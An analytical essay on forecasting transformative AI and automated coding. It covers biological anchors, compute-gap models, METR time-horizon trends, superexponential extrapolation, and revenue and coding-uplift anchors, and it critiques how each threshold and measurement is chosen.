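| None of these | More compute than any anchor suggests | 10% |

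Of these inputs, only the genome size and the biological counts are close to being observed. The weights are judgements. If transformative AI arrives, we might learn which anchor came closest, but we couldn't confirm that 30% was the right weight for it.

To get a date, Cotra projected when a developer could afford the required compute. According to *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson 2023), she assumed that software efficiency and compute per dollar would each double every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would grow quickly to about $200 billion and then by 3% a year. These assumptions gave the median date of 2050, though Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports it as 2052 and Davidson as 2053.

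The requirement refers to something only if some amount of compute would have been enough with 2020 algorithms. Davidson lists this among the assumptions of the approach. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, doubted it. He expected a shift in methods that no multiplier on old algorithms could represent, much as no amount of money would have bought an airliner in 1900. Cotra thought the assumption likely, because simple training methods had already produced many useful abilities. Nobody is going to test it by running 2020 algorithms for 10³⁶ operations. Even after transformative AI arrives, forecasters will have to use an estimate of software efficiency to convert the compute its developer used into the equivalent amount with 2020 algorithms.

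### The gap between partial and full automation

Davidson kept Cotra's requirement but changed the milestone to AI that could "readily" perform all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. "Readily" means that an organisation could profitably adapt its work to the AI within a year if it made doing so a priority. This milestone is easier to interpret than an industrial revolution, and it allows for partial progress, which Davidson measured by the share of tasks AI could do, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020.

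In the best-guess scenario, AI can do all tasks at 10³⁶ operations and 20% of them at 10³², both with 2020 algorithms. The ratio between the two, here 10,000, is the "effective FLOP gap". Davidson considered anything from 10 to 100 million plausible and cited several kinds of weak evidence:

- GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2. Davidson guessed that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size, or a factor of about 100,000.
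- Among humans, a brain 10% larger goes with about 5 extra IQ points. Extrapolating "heroically", a brain ten times larger would add 120 points, which suggests a gap of only about 100.
- If short training examples are enough for 20% of tasks but the rest need long ones, the gap would be larger than 100,000.

The gap matters because AI speeds up its own development while crossing it. Davidson's median forecast for going from 20% to 100% was about three years, or 3.6 in the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*. A simpler calculation that assumed no help from AI gave eight years.

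*GATE* uses the same two ideas. *T* is the effective compute needed to automate every task, and Δ is the number of tenfold increases between the point where automation starts to rise and the point where it is complete. Between those points, the share of tasks that AI can do is

$$f = f_0 + (1 - f_0)\,\frac{\log_{10} C - (\log_{10} T - \Delta)}{\Delta}$$

where *f*₀ is the share already automated and *C* is the effective compute of the largest training run, adjusted for extra computing power at run time. The default *T* is 10³⁶·⁵, "a rough central estimate from Cotra", with a range from 10³³ to 10⁴¹. The default *f*₀ is 10%.

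*GATE* sets Δ as a fraction of the distance from the largest run in early 2025 to *T*, given as 0.55 in the table of defaults and 0.52 in the accompanying text. With 0.55, Δ is about 5.9 orders of magnitude, a factor of nearly a million, compared with Davidson's 10,000. Automation then starts to rise at roughly 4 × 10³⁰ operations, and each further tenfold increase automates another 15% of tasks.

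Different observations could pin down these inputs:

| Input | Davidson | *GATE* | What could fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for all tasks | 10³⁶ | 10³⁶·⁵ | Training an AI that can do them all, which would set an upper limit |
| Share of tasks at the start of the gap | 20% | 10% | Testing AI on a large sample of jobs |
| Size of the gap | 10⁴ | about 10⁵·⁹ | Repeating those tests as training compute grows |

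AI could in principle be tested on a sample of jobs, but Davidson admits the share of tasks it can automate is hard to measure and that the economy keeps creating new tasks. The choice of 20% was "fairly arbitrary". Economic data are a cruder check. Davidson estimated that AI able to automate 20% of tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world output if companies used it wherever it was profitable. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth in the *GATE* model can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Automation of a large share of tasks should therefore eventually show up in national accounts, although slow adoption could delay this.

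*GATE*'s starting share of automated tasks, 10%, is closer to a quantity internal to the model. One of the two arguments for it starts from spending on computing, which had reached 0.1% of world output by the 2000s. Epoch AI used *GATE*'s production function to calculate what share of automated tasks would justify that spending, so a different production function would give a different share.

*GATE* also mixes units. Cotra's requirement assumes 2020 algorithms, but *GATE* sets software efficiency to 1 at the start of 2025 and counts the largest run then as 5 × 10²⁵ operations. If algorithms had become three times as efficient each year since 2020, that run would be worth about 10²⁸ operations in Cotra's units, and leaving out the conversion would make full automation look 243 times further away in compute than it should. This mismatch may matter little to users exploring how automation affects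 the economy. Epoch AI says *GATE*'s results are not its forecasts and describes the quantitative ones as "substantially more uncertain and unreliable" than the general patterns.

### How much text a judge needs

In 2023, Epoch AI published the Direct Approach, which estimates the compute from text instead of brains. Epoch AI argues that an AI would probably be transformative if it could write scientific papers that experts couldn't tell from real ones, even after reading many of them. The compute needed to train such an AI would then be enough for transformative AI, but another route may need less, so the method gives an upper bound.

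The method works because a language model's loss determines how easily a judge can detect its writing. Let ε be the part of the loss above the unavoidable minimum. An ideal judge who sees real text gains, on average, ε units of evidence per token that a human wrote it, measured in natural logarithms of the odds. Reaching odds of ten to one therefore takes about ln(10)/ε tokens. Human judges need more text, and Epoch AI multiplies by a "slowdown factor" *s* to account for this. The number of tokens *k* that a human judge needs is then

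$$k \approx s \times \frac{\ln 10}{\varepsilon}$$

Epoch AI chose a range of 2,000 to 222,000 for *k*, based on the length of a scientific manuscript and an internal poll. It estimated *s* from another internal poll, with a median of 53.1 and a 15th to 85th percentile range of 9.84 to 290. Epoch AI calls *s* "perhaps the most subjective" parameter because nobody had good data on how quickly trained judges can detect AI writing.

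With a *k* of 21,000, near the middle of the range, and a slowdown factor *s* of 53.1, the model's excess loss ε must fall to about 0.006. Epoch AI's constants for the Chinchilla scaling law, which predicts loss from model size and data, then imply about 10³⁴ operations. The required compute falls with roughly the 6.5th power of *s*. It is about 5 × 10³⁸ operations if *s* is 9.84, and about 10²⁹ if *s* is 290, because judges who are easier to fool set a lower standard. These two values of *s* bound the middle 70% of a distribution based on a poll of Epoch's own staff, so the requirement varies by nearly ten orders of magnitude within that range.

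The slowdown factor, at least, has a clear referent. Researchers could measure it by giving judges a mixture of human and AI writing and recording how much they read before deciding which is which. The scaling law would be harder to check at such a tiny excess loss, which is far below that of the models used to fit it.

Epoch AI made one more judgement to turn the upper bound into a central estimate. It reduced the bound's distance above 10²⁵, measured on a logarithmic scale, to five-sevenths, which lowers 10³⁴ to about 3 × 10³¹. Combined with projections of spending, chips and algorithms, this gave a median date of 2029.

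### Learning from transformative AI's absence

Failures to produce transformative AI can rule out low estimates of the compute it requires. Cotra gave almost no probability to values below 10²³ operations, the compute used for DeepMind's StarCraft-playing AlphaStar, and reduced the probability of values up to 10²⁷. If so little compute were enough, some company would probably have already trained transformative AI, or at least something with a massive economic impact. This adjustment removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability. Epoch AI made a gentler adjustment that also considers how long developers have had to experiment at each scale.

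The method is partly defensible because evidence constrains the estimate, even though nobody can observe the threshold. Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* likewise defends Cotra's approach while accepting most of the criticisms.

Suppose a forecaster believes that the requirement lies between 10²⁵ and 10³⁷ operations, with every tenfold step equally likely, so the median is 10³¹. A developer then trains a model with 10²⁷ operations, and it isn't transformative. This rules out two of the twelve steps and raises the median to 10³². But the forecast date need not become later, because the chance that the next tenfold increase will meet the requirement has also risen, from one in twelve to one in ten.

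In practice, the forecaster has to put the run and the requirement into the same units. If the requirement assumes 2020 algorithms and the run takes place in 2026, its value depends on six years of algorithmic progress. The next table compares Cotra's assumption with the ends of the range of 3 to 60 times a year from the previous section:

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | The run in 2020 units | New median requirement |
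|---|---|---|
| 1.32 (Cotra's assumption) | 5 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10³² |
| 3 | 7 × 10²⁹ | 3 × 10³³ |
| 60 | 5 × 10³⁷ | None left, since the run exceeds the whole range |

The same failed run can therefore count as modest evidence or contradict everything the forecaster believed. Effective compute depends on which older algorithm the forecaster compares against, so there may be no single correct row.

A failed run is also weaker evidence than the example suggests. Cotra's requirement assumes that researchers have two to five years to learn how to use the compute, so one disappointing model doesn't show that the amount used to train it is too small.

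### How the forecasts have fared

The main retrospective, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), concludes that Cotra was right about a great deal, including the importance of compute and the huge growth in spending, and that her main mistake was underestimating algorithmic progress. She had relied largely on a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, and assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower. She expected gains of about 30% a year, but Epoch AI later estimated that they were threefold a year. Altogether, effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she expected.

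Starting from 10²³ operations in 2020, about the size of GPT-3's training run, training compute would reach 10³⁶ operations around 2043 if it grew 3.6-fold a year, or around 2033 if it grew 10.7-fold a year.

Astral Codex Ten presents this as encouraging, because correcting one or two inputs would have produced a forecast close to what many people now expect. It cites John Crox's 2025 update of Davidson's model, which arrived at 2030. But faster growth alone moved that model's date only from 2040 to late 2034. The rest came from lowering the compute requirement from 10³⁶ to about 2 × 10³², based on a guess that AI systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. So the retrospectives are good evidence that Cotra underestimated the speed of progress, but they don't test the compute requirement. Agreement with current expectations doesn't test it either, since those expectations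 are also forecasts.

Forecasters who adopt the faster growth rate should also apply it to the past. At 10.7-fold a year, the largest runs of 2026 would equal about 10²⁹ operations in 2020 units, well above the lifetime anchor's central estimate of 10²⁷. The absence of transformative AI is then evidence against more of Cotra's original range, which raises the estimated requirement and offsets some of the effect of faster growth.

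Astral Codex Ten also argues that evidence has ruled out the short-horizon anchor, because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and is still not transformative. This argument confuses two meanings of "horizon". Cotra's horizon is the length of experience in one training example, while METR's time horizon is the length of task that a trained AI can complete. A model that learned mostly by predicting the next word may still be able to finish an hour of programming work, so success on longer tasks doesn't show that training needed longer examples.

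## Estimating the threshold for automated coding from task length, speedup and revenue

Newer models set the compute requirement without using the brain. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the AI Futures Project argues that AI's benchmark results are now better evidence than the brain. Forecasters can extend the trend in those results to the level they expect of an Automated Coder and use the effective compute at that point as the requirement.

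If the chosen quantity doubles at a steady pace, the calculation is short:

$$\text{time to milestone} = \text{doubling time} \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{level at the milestone}}{\text{level today}}\right)$$

The level today and the doubling time can come from data. The level at the milestone is a guess, and a steady pace is an assumption. The AI Futures Project has used three quantities in this way:

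| Anchor | What forecasters can measure | What they guess |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | The length of task AI completes now, and how fast it has grown | The length an Automated Coder needs, and whether doublings get easier |
| Coding uplift | How much AI speeds up programmers now, and how fast that has grown | The speedup at which AI no longer needs the programmers |
| Revenue | What the leading AI company earns now, and how fast that has grown | What it will earn when it has an Automated Coder, and when growth will slow |

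The full AI Futures Model extrapolates these trends over effective compute instead of calendar time, so a shortage of chips delays the milestone and help from AI research assistants brings it forward. The calendar version ignores both effects but makes it easier to see which numbers matter.

### How METR measures time horizon

METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, known as baseliners, and times them on a set of tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task's length is usually the geometric mean of the baseliners' successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check. The AI then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

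$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(b\,(\ln H_{50} - \ln t)\big)$$

Here *t* is the task's length, σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Rosetta Stone equation, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *H*₅₀ is the length at which the AI succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is *H*₅₀ / 4^(1/*b*). GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes.

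The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works, and AI usually finishes several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the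 typical difference between two baseliners (the people timed on the tasks) would change them by a factor of 2.3.

METR may have given the longer tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler could not test and that also worries Kokotajlo. If so, the people who did the short tasks would have needed more time for the long ones than METR recorded, and AI has progressed faster than the trend suggests.

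The choice of tasks affects time horizon more than the choice of people does. METR's tasks are mostly software, and METR (2026) noted in January that horizons are similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. At one doubling every 4.5 months, that gap equals two to two and a half years of progress. Time horizon therefore depends on a convention about which tasks to include, just as inflation depends on which goods are in the basket.

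METR's tasks are also self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and its baseliners have no more background than a new hire. An AI with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee who knows the company's code does in a day. This is partly why forecasters choose thresholds of months or years for an Automated Coder and disagree so much about them.

Because the fitted curve has only two adjustable numbers, results on long tasks affect its height at short ones, and therefore the 80% horizon that these forecasts use. METR acknowledges that improving at tasks an AI usually fails can lower its 80% horizon. Suppose a successor to GPT-5 improved only on long tasks, so that its 50% horizon rose to 180 minutes and its curve became flatter, with *b* falling from 0.82 to 0.65. Its 80% horizon would drop from 25 minutes to 21, even though it did no worse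 on any task.

The most serious problem is that METR is running out of tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that most of the tasks in the original measurements took people eight hours or less. Each doubling of length makes a new task more expensive to build and to time. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would have "basically given up" by 2027. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that measurement is becoming more difficult.

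A working year is about 2,000 hours, so a forecaster who thinks an Automated Coder needs a one-year horizon is extending the trend seven doublings past the longest horizon METR can measure reliably.

### A curve that reaches infinity

The shape of the trend matters a lot over seven doublings. The AI 2027 forecasters used the 80% time horizon to predict a superhuman coder, an AI that does the work of a company's best programmers much faster and more cheaply. Nikola Jurkovic guessed that a superhuman coder requires a horizon of 1.5 months, and Lifland guessed 10 years. Both started from a horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months.

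They gave about equal weight to two curves. On the exponential curve, the doubling time stays at 4.5 months. On the "superexponential" one, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the second takes 4.05 months, the third about 3.6, and so on. Writing *T*₀ for the initial doubling time and α for the 10% reduction, the time needed for *n* doublings is

$$t = T_0\left[1 + (1-\alpha) + \dots + (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right] = \frac{T_0}{\alpha}\left[1 - (1-\alpha)^n\right]$$

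As *n* grows, (1 − α)ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds *T*₀/α. With *T*₀ at 4.5 months and α at 0.1, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. Solving for the horizon *H*, which starts at *H*₀, gives

$$H(t) = H_0\left(1 - \frac{\alpha t}{T_0}\right)^{\ln 2/\ln(1-\alpha)} = \frac{15\text{ minutes}}{(1 - t/45)^{6.58}}$$

with *t* in months. After 45 months the denominator is zero and the horizon is infinite.

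At 167 working hours a month, 1.5 months is about 1,000 times the starting horizon and 10 years about 80,000 times. The two thresholds then arrive as follows:

| Threshold | Doublings needed | Exponential | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

(The AI 2027 forecasters also added a speedup from AI-assisted research to both curves, which these figures leave out.)

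The forecasters' estimates of the threshold differed by a factor of 80. That difference shifts the predicted date of reaching the threshold by more than two years on the exponential curve but by less than eight months on the other curve.

A superexponential forecast also depends little on the measured starting horizon, *H*₀. If the true horizon in early 2025 were one second instead of the 15 minutes METR measured, the exponential curve would reach the 1.5-month threshold 44 months later. The superexponential curve would reach it only 10 months later, and its horizon would still become infinite on the same date, because the formula for that date, *T*₀/α, does not include *H*₀.

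The date depends instead on α, which nobody had measured. The 10-year threshold arrives after 51 months if each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, and after 28 months if each takes 15% less.

Early data can't show which curve is right. After 12 months, the exponential gives a horizon of 1.6 hours and the superexponential 1.9 hours, a difference well within METR's error bars, which have typically been a factor of two in each direction. By 36 months, the exponential gives 64 hours and the superexponential about five working years.

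METR measured GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes in August 2025. This was little evidence about α, because both curves give 28 minutes for that month. The forum user tdko called it strong evidence against the superexponential because a graph published with AI 2027 showed four hours by the end of 2025. The formula above gives only about an hour for that date, so the result counted against the graph, which did not come from the model.

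### Why doublings might get easier

The AI Futures Project kept this kind of growth in its later model, but there each doubling takes less effective compute than the last, instead of less calendar time. It argues that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length. The horizon would then be infinite, and exponential growth never reaches infinity.

Kokotajlo has a toy model of how this could happen, which came up in a discussion with readers on the blog of the AI Futures Project. Suppose that people and AI both achieve more the longer they work on a task. AI starts ahead because it knows so much, but people gain more from each extra hour. The AI's horizon is the point where people catch up:

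$$\text{horizon} = \frac{\text{AI's head start}}{\text{people's gain per hour} - \text{AI's gain per hour}}$$

If an AI starts 10 points ahead of people, and people gain 1 point an hour, the AI's horizon is 20 hours when it gains 0.5 points an hour, 100 hours when it gains 0.9, and 1,000 hours when it gains 0.99. Once the AI gains as much per hour as people do, people never catch up. Steady improvement in the AI's hourly gain therefore makes its horizon grow faster and faster.

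A physicist in the discussion objected that any AI is a finite system, and that chess engines have far surpassed grandmasters without solving infinitely long puzzles. The physicist argued that an AI with a horizon of 10 years could already do more than most programmers achieve in a career, so an exponential trend could pass the human level and continue. Another reader answered that people can do things no mouse could do in any amount of time, so people have an infinite horizon relative to mice.

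Much of this dispute comes from two meanings of "horizon". In the toy model, the horizon is the task length at which people overtake AI, which can be infinite. METR's horizon is the task length at which the AI's success rate falls to 50% or 80%, however well people do. An AI that beats people at every length might still fail half of all century-long projects, so its METR horizon would be finite. The argument therefore doesn't show that METR's horizon must reach infinity, and even if it did, it would not give a value for α.

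So far, the data give little support to the idea that each doubling is easier than the last. METR compared curves for models released from 2019 to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which also reaches infinity at a finite date. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of length adds the same difficulty. Difficulty for AI rose by a nearly constant amount per doubling, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly more difficult. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, which is the opposite of what the superexponential curve assumes. These tasks are much shorter than the thresholds, however, and the pattern could change for projects that take months.

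The trend sped up after 2024. Kokotajlo thought this could be an early sign of superexponential growth, but he leaned towards the explanation that companies had rapidly expanded reinforcement learning and could not keep doing so at the same pace.

The forecast depends heavily on this assumption, which the AI Futures Model represents with a "doubling difficulty growth factor", where a value of 1 means exponential growth. METR found that changing this factor could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, and suspects that time horizon is "too poorly defined" to determine the factor's value. With Kokotajlo's December 2025 settings, switching to exponential growth delayed the milestone by five years, to 2034. Also setting the doubling time to about four months, closer to the recent trend, brought it back to 2030.

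Kokotajlo was unsure about keeping the other settings fixed, because someone who expects exponential growth would probably also choose a lower threshold. He agreed with the physicist that this combination is reasonable. A threshold is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the growth curve assumed with it. Lifland's threshold in that version of the model was a task length of 125 years. That would be extremely high if growth were exponential, but a curve that heads to infinity reaches 125 years shortly after it reaches one year.

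### Extrapolating the speedup of coding

Because of these problems, the AI Futures Project moved most of its weight in August 2026 to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the forecasters track uplift minus 1 and assume that it doubles at a fixed pace. Their simplest version has three parameters:

$$t = D \,\log_2\left(\frac{u_{AC} - 1}{u_0 - 1}\right)$$

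*u*₀ is the uplift today, *D* is the time it takes for uplift minus 1 to double, and *u*_AC is the uplift at which an Automated Coder arrives. Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2 for *u*₀, 5 months for *D* and 20 for *u*_AC. With these values, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

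Changing one parameter at a time shows which of them matter:

| Uplift today | Doubling time | Uplift at the milestone | Time to milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 months |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 months |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 months |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 months |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 months |

The full AI Futures Model produces a value of 32 at the milestone, and using 32 instead of 20 adds less than four months. This is an improvement on time horizon, for which forecasters' thresholds ranged from months to more than a century.

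Uncertainty about the present has become more important instead. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound because a METR study had found uplifts between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought were too low. The 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff. AI helps only a little at an uplift of either 1.04 or 1.2, but switching from one to the other moves the milestone by nearly a year, because subtracting 1 leaves 0.04 and 0.2, and the second is five times the first.

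The evidence for the doubling time is also thin. In two surveys at Anthropic, seven months apart, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4. Uplift minus 1 therefore grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because the later figure was for Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly out of respect for colleagues whose "subjective sense" was that growth is slower. The two figures are also hard to compare, because the 1.25 is a median among 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the 4 is a geometric mean from a different survey.

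A large uplift also may not mean that AI can work alone, as a commenter pointed out. If AI does 95% of the coding instantly and people do the other 5%, the job takes a twentieth of the time, which is an uplift of 20. But a company that fired the people would never finish the job. The AI Futures Project defines an Automated Coder as an AI for which the leading company would rather fire its human engineers than give up using AI for coding. This definition compares the loss from giving up AI with the loss from firing the engineers, and uplift measures only the first.

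The full model deals with this by tracking the share of coding tasks that AI can do. The share follows an S-shaped curve that would level off above 100%, at 105% by default, so a capable enough AI can do all of them. If the curve levelled off at exactly 100%, people would always be better at some tasks. METR calls the 105% "somewhat arbitrary".

Forecasters fit this part of the model by choosing the present uplift, the spread of difficulty across coding tasks, and one other number. With the time horizon or revenue anchor, that number is the capability at which the Automated Coder arrives. With the uplift anchor, it is how long uplift minus 1 currently takes to double, and the model calculates the capability from it. Forecasters don't estimate the uplift of 32 directly. It results from the model's equations and settings such as the 105%, so it is closer to model-internal than judged. Researchers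 could measure a company's uplift on the day it gained an Automated Coder, but the result would test all the assumptions at once.

### Extrapolating revenue

Revenue looks like the most solid of the three anchors, because companies count it in dollars. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project described a simple extrapolation from revenue. Frontier AI revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually, and at that pace it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031.

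The August version applies to the leading AI developer and links revenue to capability. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the forecasters use an exponential function:

$$\text{revenue} = \text{revenue today} \times 10^{(\text{ECI} - \text{ECI today})/15}$$

They then guess how much the developer will earn when it first has an Automated Coder, and the equation gives the corresponding ECI.

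With ECI rising by 15 points a year, this relationship implies that revenue grows tenfold each year, about as fast as Anthropic's had grown for several years. The forecasters expected growth to slow, so they replaced the measured rate with their own estimate, a median of five- to sevenfold a year. This is sensible because revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much of its computing power a company uses to serve customers.

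The threshold is harder to justify. Suppose the leading developer earns $50 billion a year and its revenue grows sixfold annually. If an Automated Coder corresponds to annual revenue of $1 trillion, the milestone is 20 months away; if it corresponds to $10 trillion, the milestone is 35 months away. There is no obvious evidence for choosing one figure over the other, because a company could keep its best coding AI for internal use and earn nothing from it directly, or earn a trillion dollars from customer service and search while still employing thousands of programmers.

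### Whether agreement between the anchors adds confidence

In August 2026, the three anchors gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. Lifland and colleagues called this a "somewhat encouraging sign" that their forecasts were robust. Kokotajlo was struck that the methods agreed "independently", which made him slightly more confident. A fourth calculation gave a similar date. Kokotajlo judged that events were moving at about 75% of the speed in the AI 2027 scenario, which would put the milestone in mid-2027. At 60% of that speed, it would fall in early 2028.

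Agreement between forecasts is good evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose each of three methods is typically wrong by 12 months. If the errors are independent, the average of the three is typically wrong by about 7 months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is typically wrong by about 11 months.

The dates from the three anchors are likely to be highly correlated. All three anchors use the same model and the same projections of chips, staff and effective compute, so a mistake in those projections moves every date in the same direction. Each forecaster also guessed the threshold for all three anchors. Someone who already expects an Automated Coder in about two years will tend to choose a revenue, a speedup and a task length that seem right for an AI two years away. A forecaster can do this honestly, because a wide range of thresholds is plausible. For example,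 if revenue grows sixfold a year, a threshold of 23 times today's revenue gives the same 21 months as the uplift model, and it would be hard to argue that 23 is more plausible than 10 or 60.

The forecasters acknowledged this risk, writing that they may have been "subconsciously biased" towards their existing views and that they tried not to look at results while choosing parameters. Kokotajlo reported guessing the parameters without doing the arithmetic in his head. Lifland, however, had seen the results of the simple uplift model before setting his uplift parameters. These precautions make deliberate tuning unlikely, but they can't make one person's guesses independent of each other. The guesses could be more independent if separate groups each set the threshold for one anchor without knowing the others' dates.

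The agreement among the three anchors in August did little to keep the forecast stable. In November, the same forecasters moved to much earlier dates because of an estimate that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. If that estimate is right, the rate of progress implied by all three anchors was too slow. The estimate could also be wrong, and outsiders can't easily check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

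The methods in the November update also agreed less closely. Lifland and colleagues used several simple extrapolations to predict when the Superhuman AI Researcher, a later milestone than the Automated Coder, would arrive. Most gave dates in the second half of 2027. The latest date, mid-2028, came from extrapolating employees' estimates of how much AI sped up their work. This method was the most similar to the anchor that Lifland and colleagues had trusted most in August.

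## How much AI speeds up coding: what has been measured

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project considered estimates of present coding uplift that ran from 1.04 to 4. Some of that spread comes from measurement error and from real differences between companies. Much of it has a simpler cause, which is that people use "uplift" or "speedup" for at least four quantities:

- the time that AI saves on a fixed task;
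- the amount of code that engineers produce;
- the value of what they produce;
- the number of engineers without AI whom a company would accept in place of one engineer with it.

### One engineer, several speedups

An example adapted from METR (2026) shows how much these can differ. An engineer works 40 hours a week, half on documents and half on pull requests, which are packages of code changes that colleagues review before adding them to a project. A document takes an hour. A pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The engineer used to finish 20 documents and 4 pull requests a week, and now finishes 20 of each.

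METR values the week's work as the square root of documents times pull requests. Under this formula, code without documents is worth little, and splitting time evenly between the two is the best choice with or without AI. For the fourth quantity, suppose people slow each other down, so a team of *n* engineers produces only *n*^0.8 times as much as one.

| Quantity | Without AI | With AI | Factor |
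|---|---|---|---|
| Time for one pull request | 5 hours | 1 hour | 5 |
| Time for the old week's work | 40 hours | 24 hours | 1.7 |
| Time for the new week's work | 120 hours | 40 hours | 3 |
| Code produced | 4 pull requests | 20 pull requests | 5 |
| Value produced | 8.9 | 20 | 2.2 |
| Engineers without AI who match the new output | – | – | 2.7 |

All of these factors are correct. Even the time saved depends on whether the task held fixed for the comparison is one pull request, a week's work from before AI, or a week's work done with AI.

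METR argues that the gain in value from AI normally lies between the time saved on the tasks people did before AI and the time saved on the tasks they do with it. The first measure understates the gain because it leaves out the benefit of switching to tasks that AI has made faster. The second overstates it because it includes tasks nobody would have done when they took longer, and counts them at the time they would have taken without AI. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) sets out the mathematics, which parallels the theory of price indices. This ordering assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time accordingly, which they may not.

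Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude made over 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic gives it as an example of work that would not have happened without AI. If the company was unwilling to spend four years of an engineer's time on the fixes, they were presumably worth less than that.

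The AI Futures Model combines the work of engineers and AI agents into a single quantity of coding labour, and defines uplift as the factor by which AI increases that quantity. The closest measure of this is the number of engineers needed to replace the AI, but there is less evidence about that number than about time spent or code produced.

### Time on a fixed task

Researchers can use a randomised trial to measure how much time AI saves. In an early trial, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues paid programmers to write a web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible (*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, 2023). They compared programmers who had GitHub Copilot, an AI that suggests code, with those who did not. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 21–56% for the speedups found in experiments on isolated tasks like this one.

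*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, 2025) studied 16 developers working on real projects, to which they had contributed for five years on average. The developers supplied 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. With AI, the tasks took 19% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. That belief implies an uplift of 1.25, but the measured uplift was 0.84.

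The slowdown result is out of date because it describes the tools of early 2025, but the gap between the speedup people believed they got and what was measured is still relevant. Most later evidence on uplift comes from asking people.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, in which 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, completed more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time tasks took by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval: a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (a 15% cut to a 9% increase). Kokotajlo used these results, expressed as uplifts of 1.2 and 1.04, as a rough lower bound.

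METR (2026) explained in February why it did not trust these results. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, although METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others could not say how long a task had taken because they worked on something else while an agent was running.

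If a developer leaves a few tasks out of a trial, the trial can miss most of AI's effect. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 2 hours each by hand and 1.9 hours with AI, and two tasks that take 20 hours each by hand and 2 hours with AI. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to about 19, an uplift of 2.9. If the developer submits only the eight small tasks, the measured uplift is 1.05.

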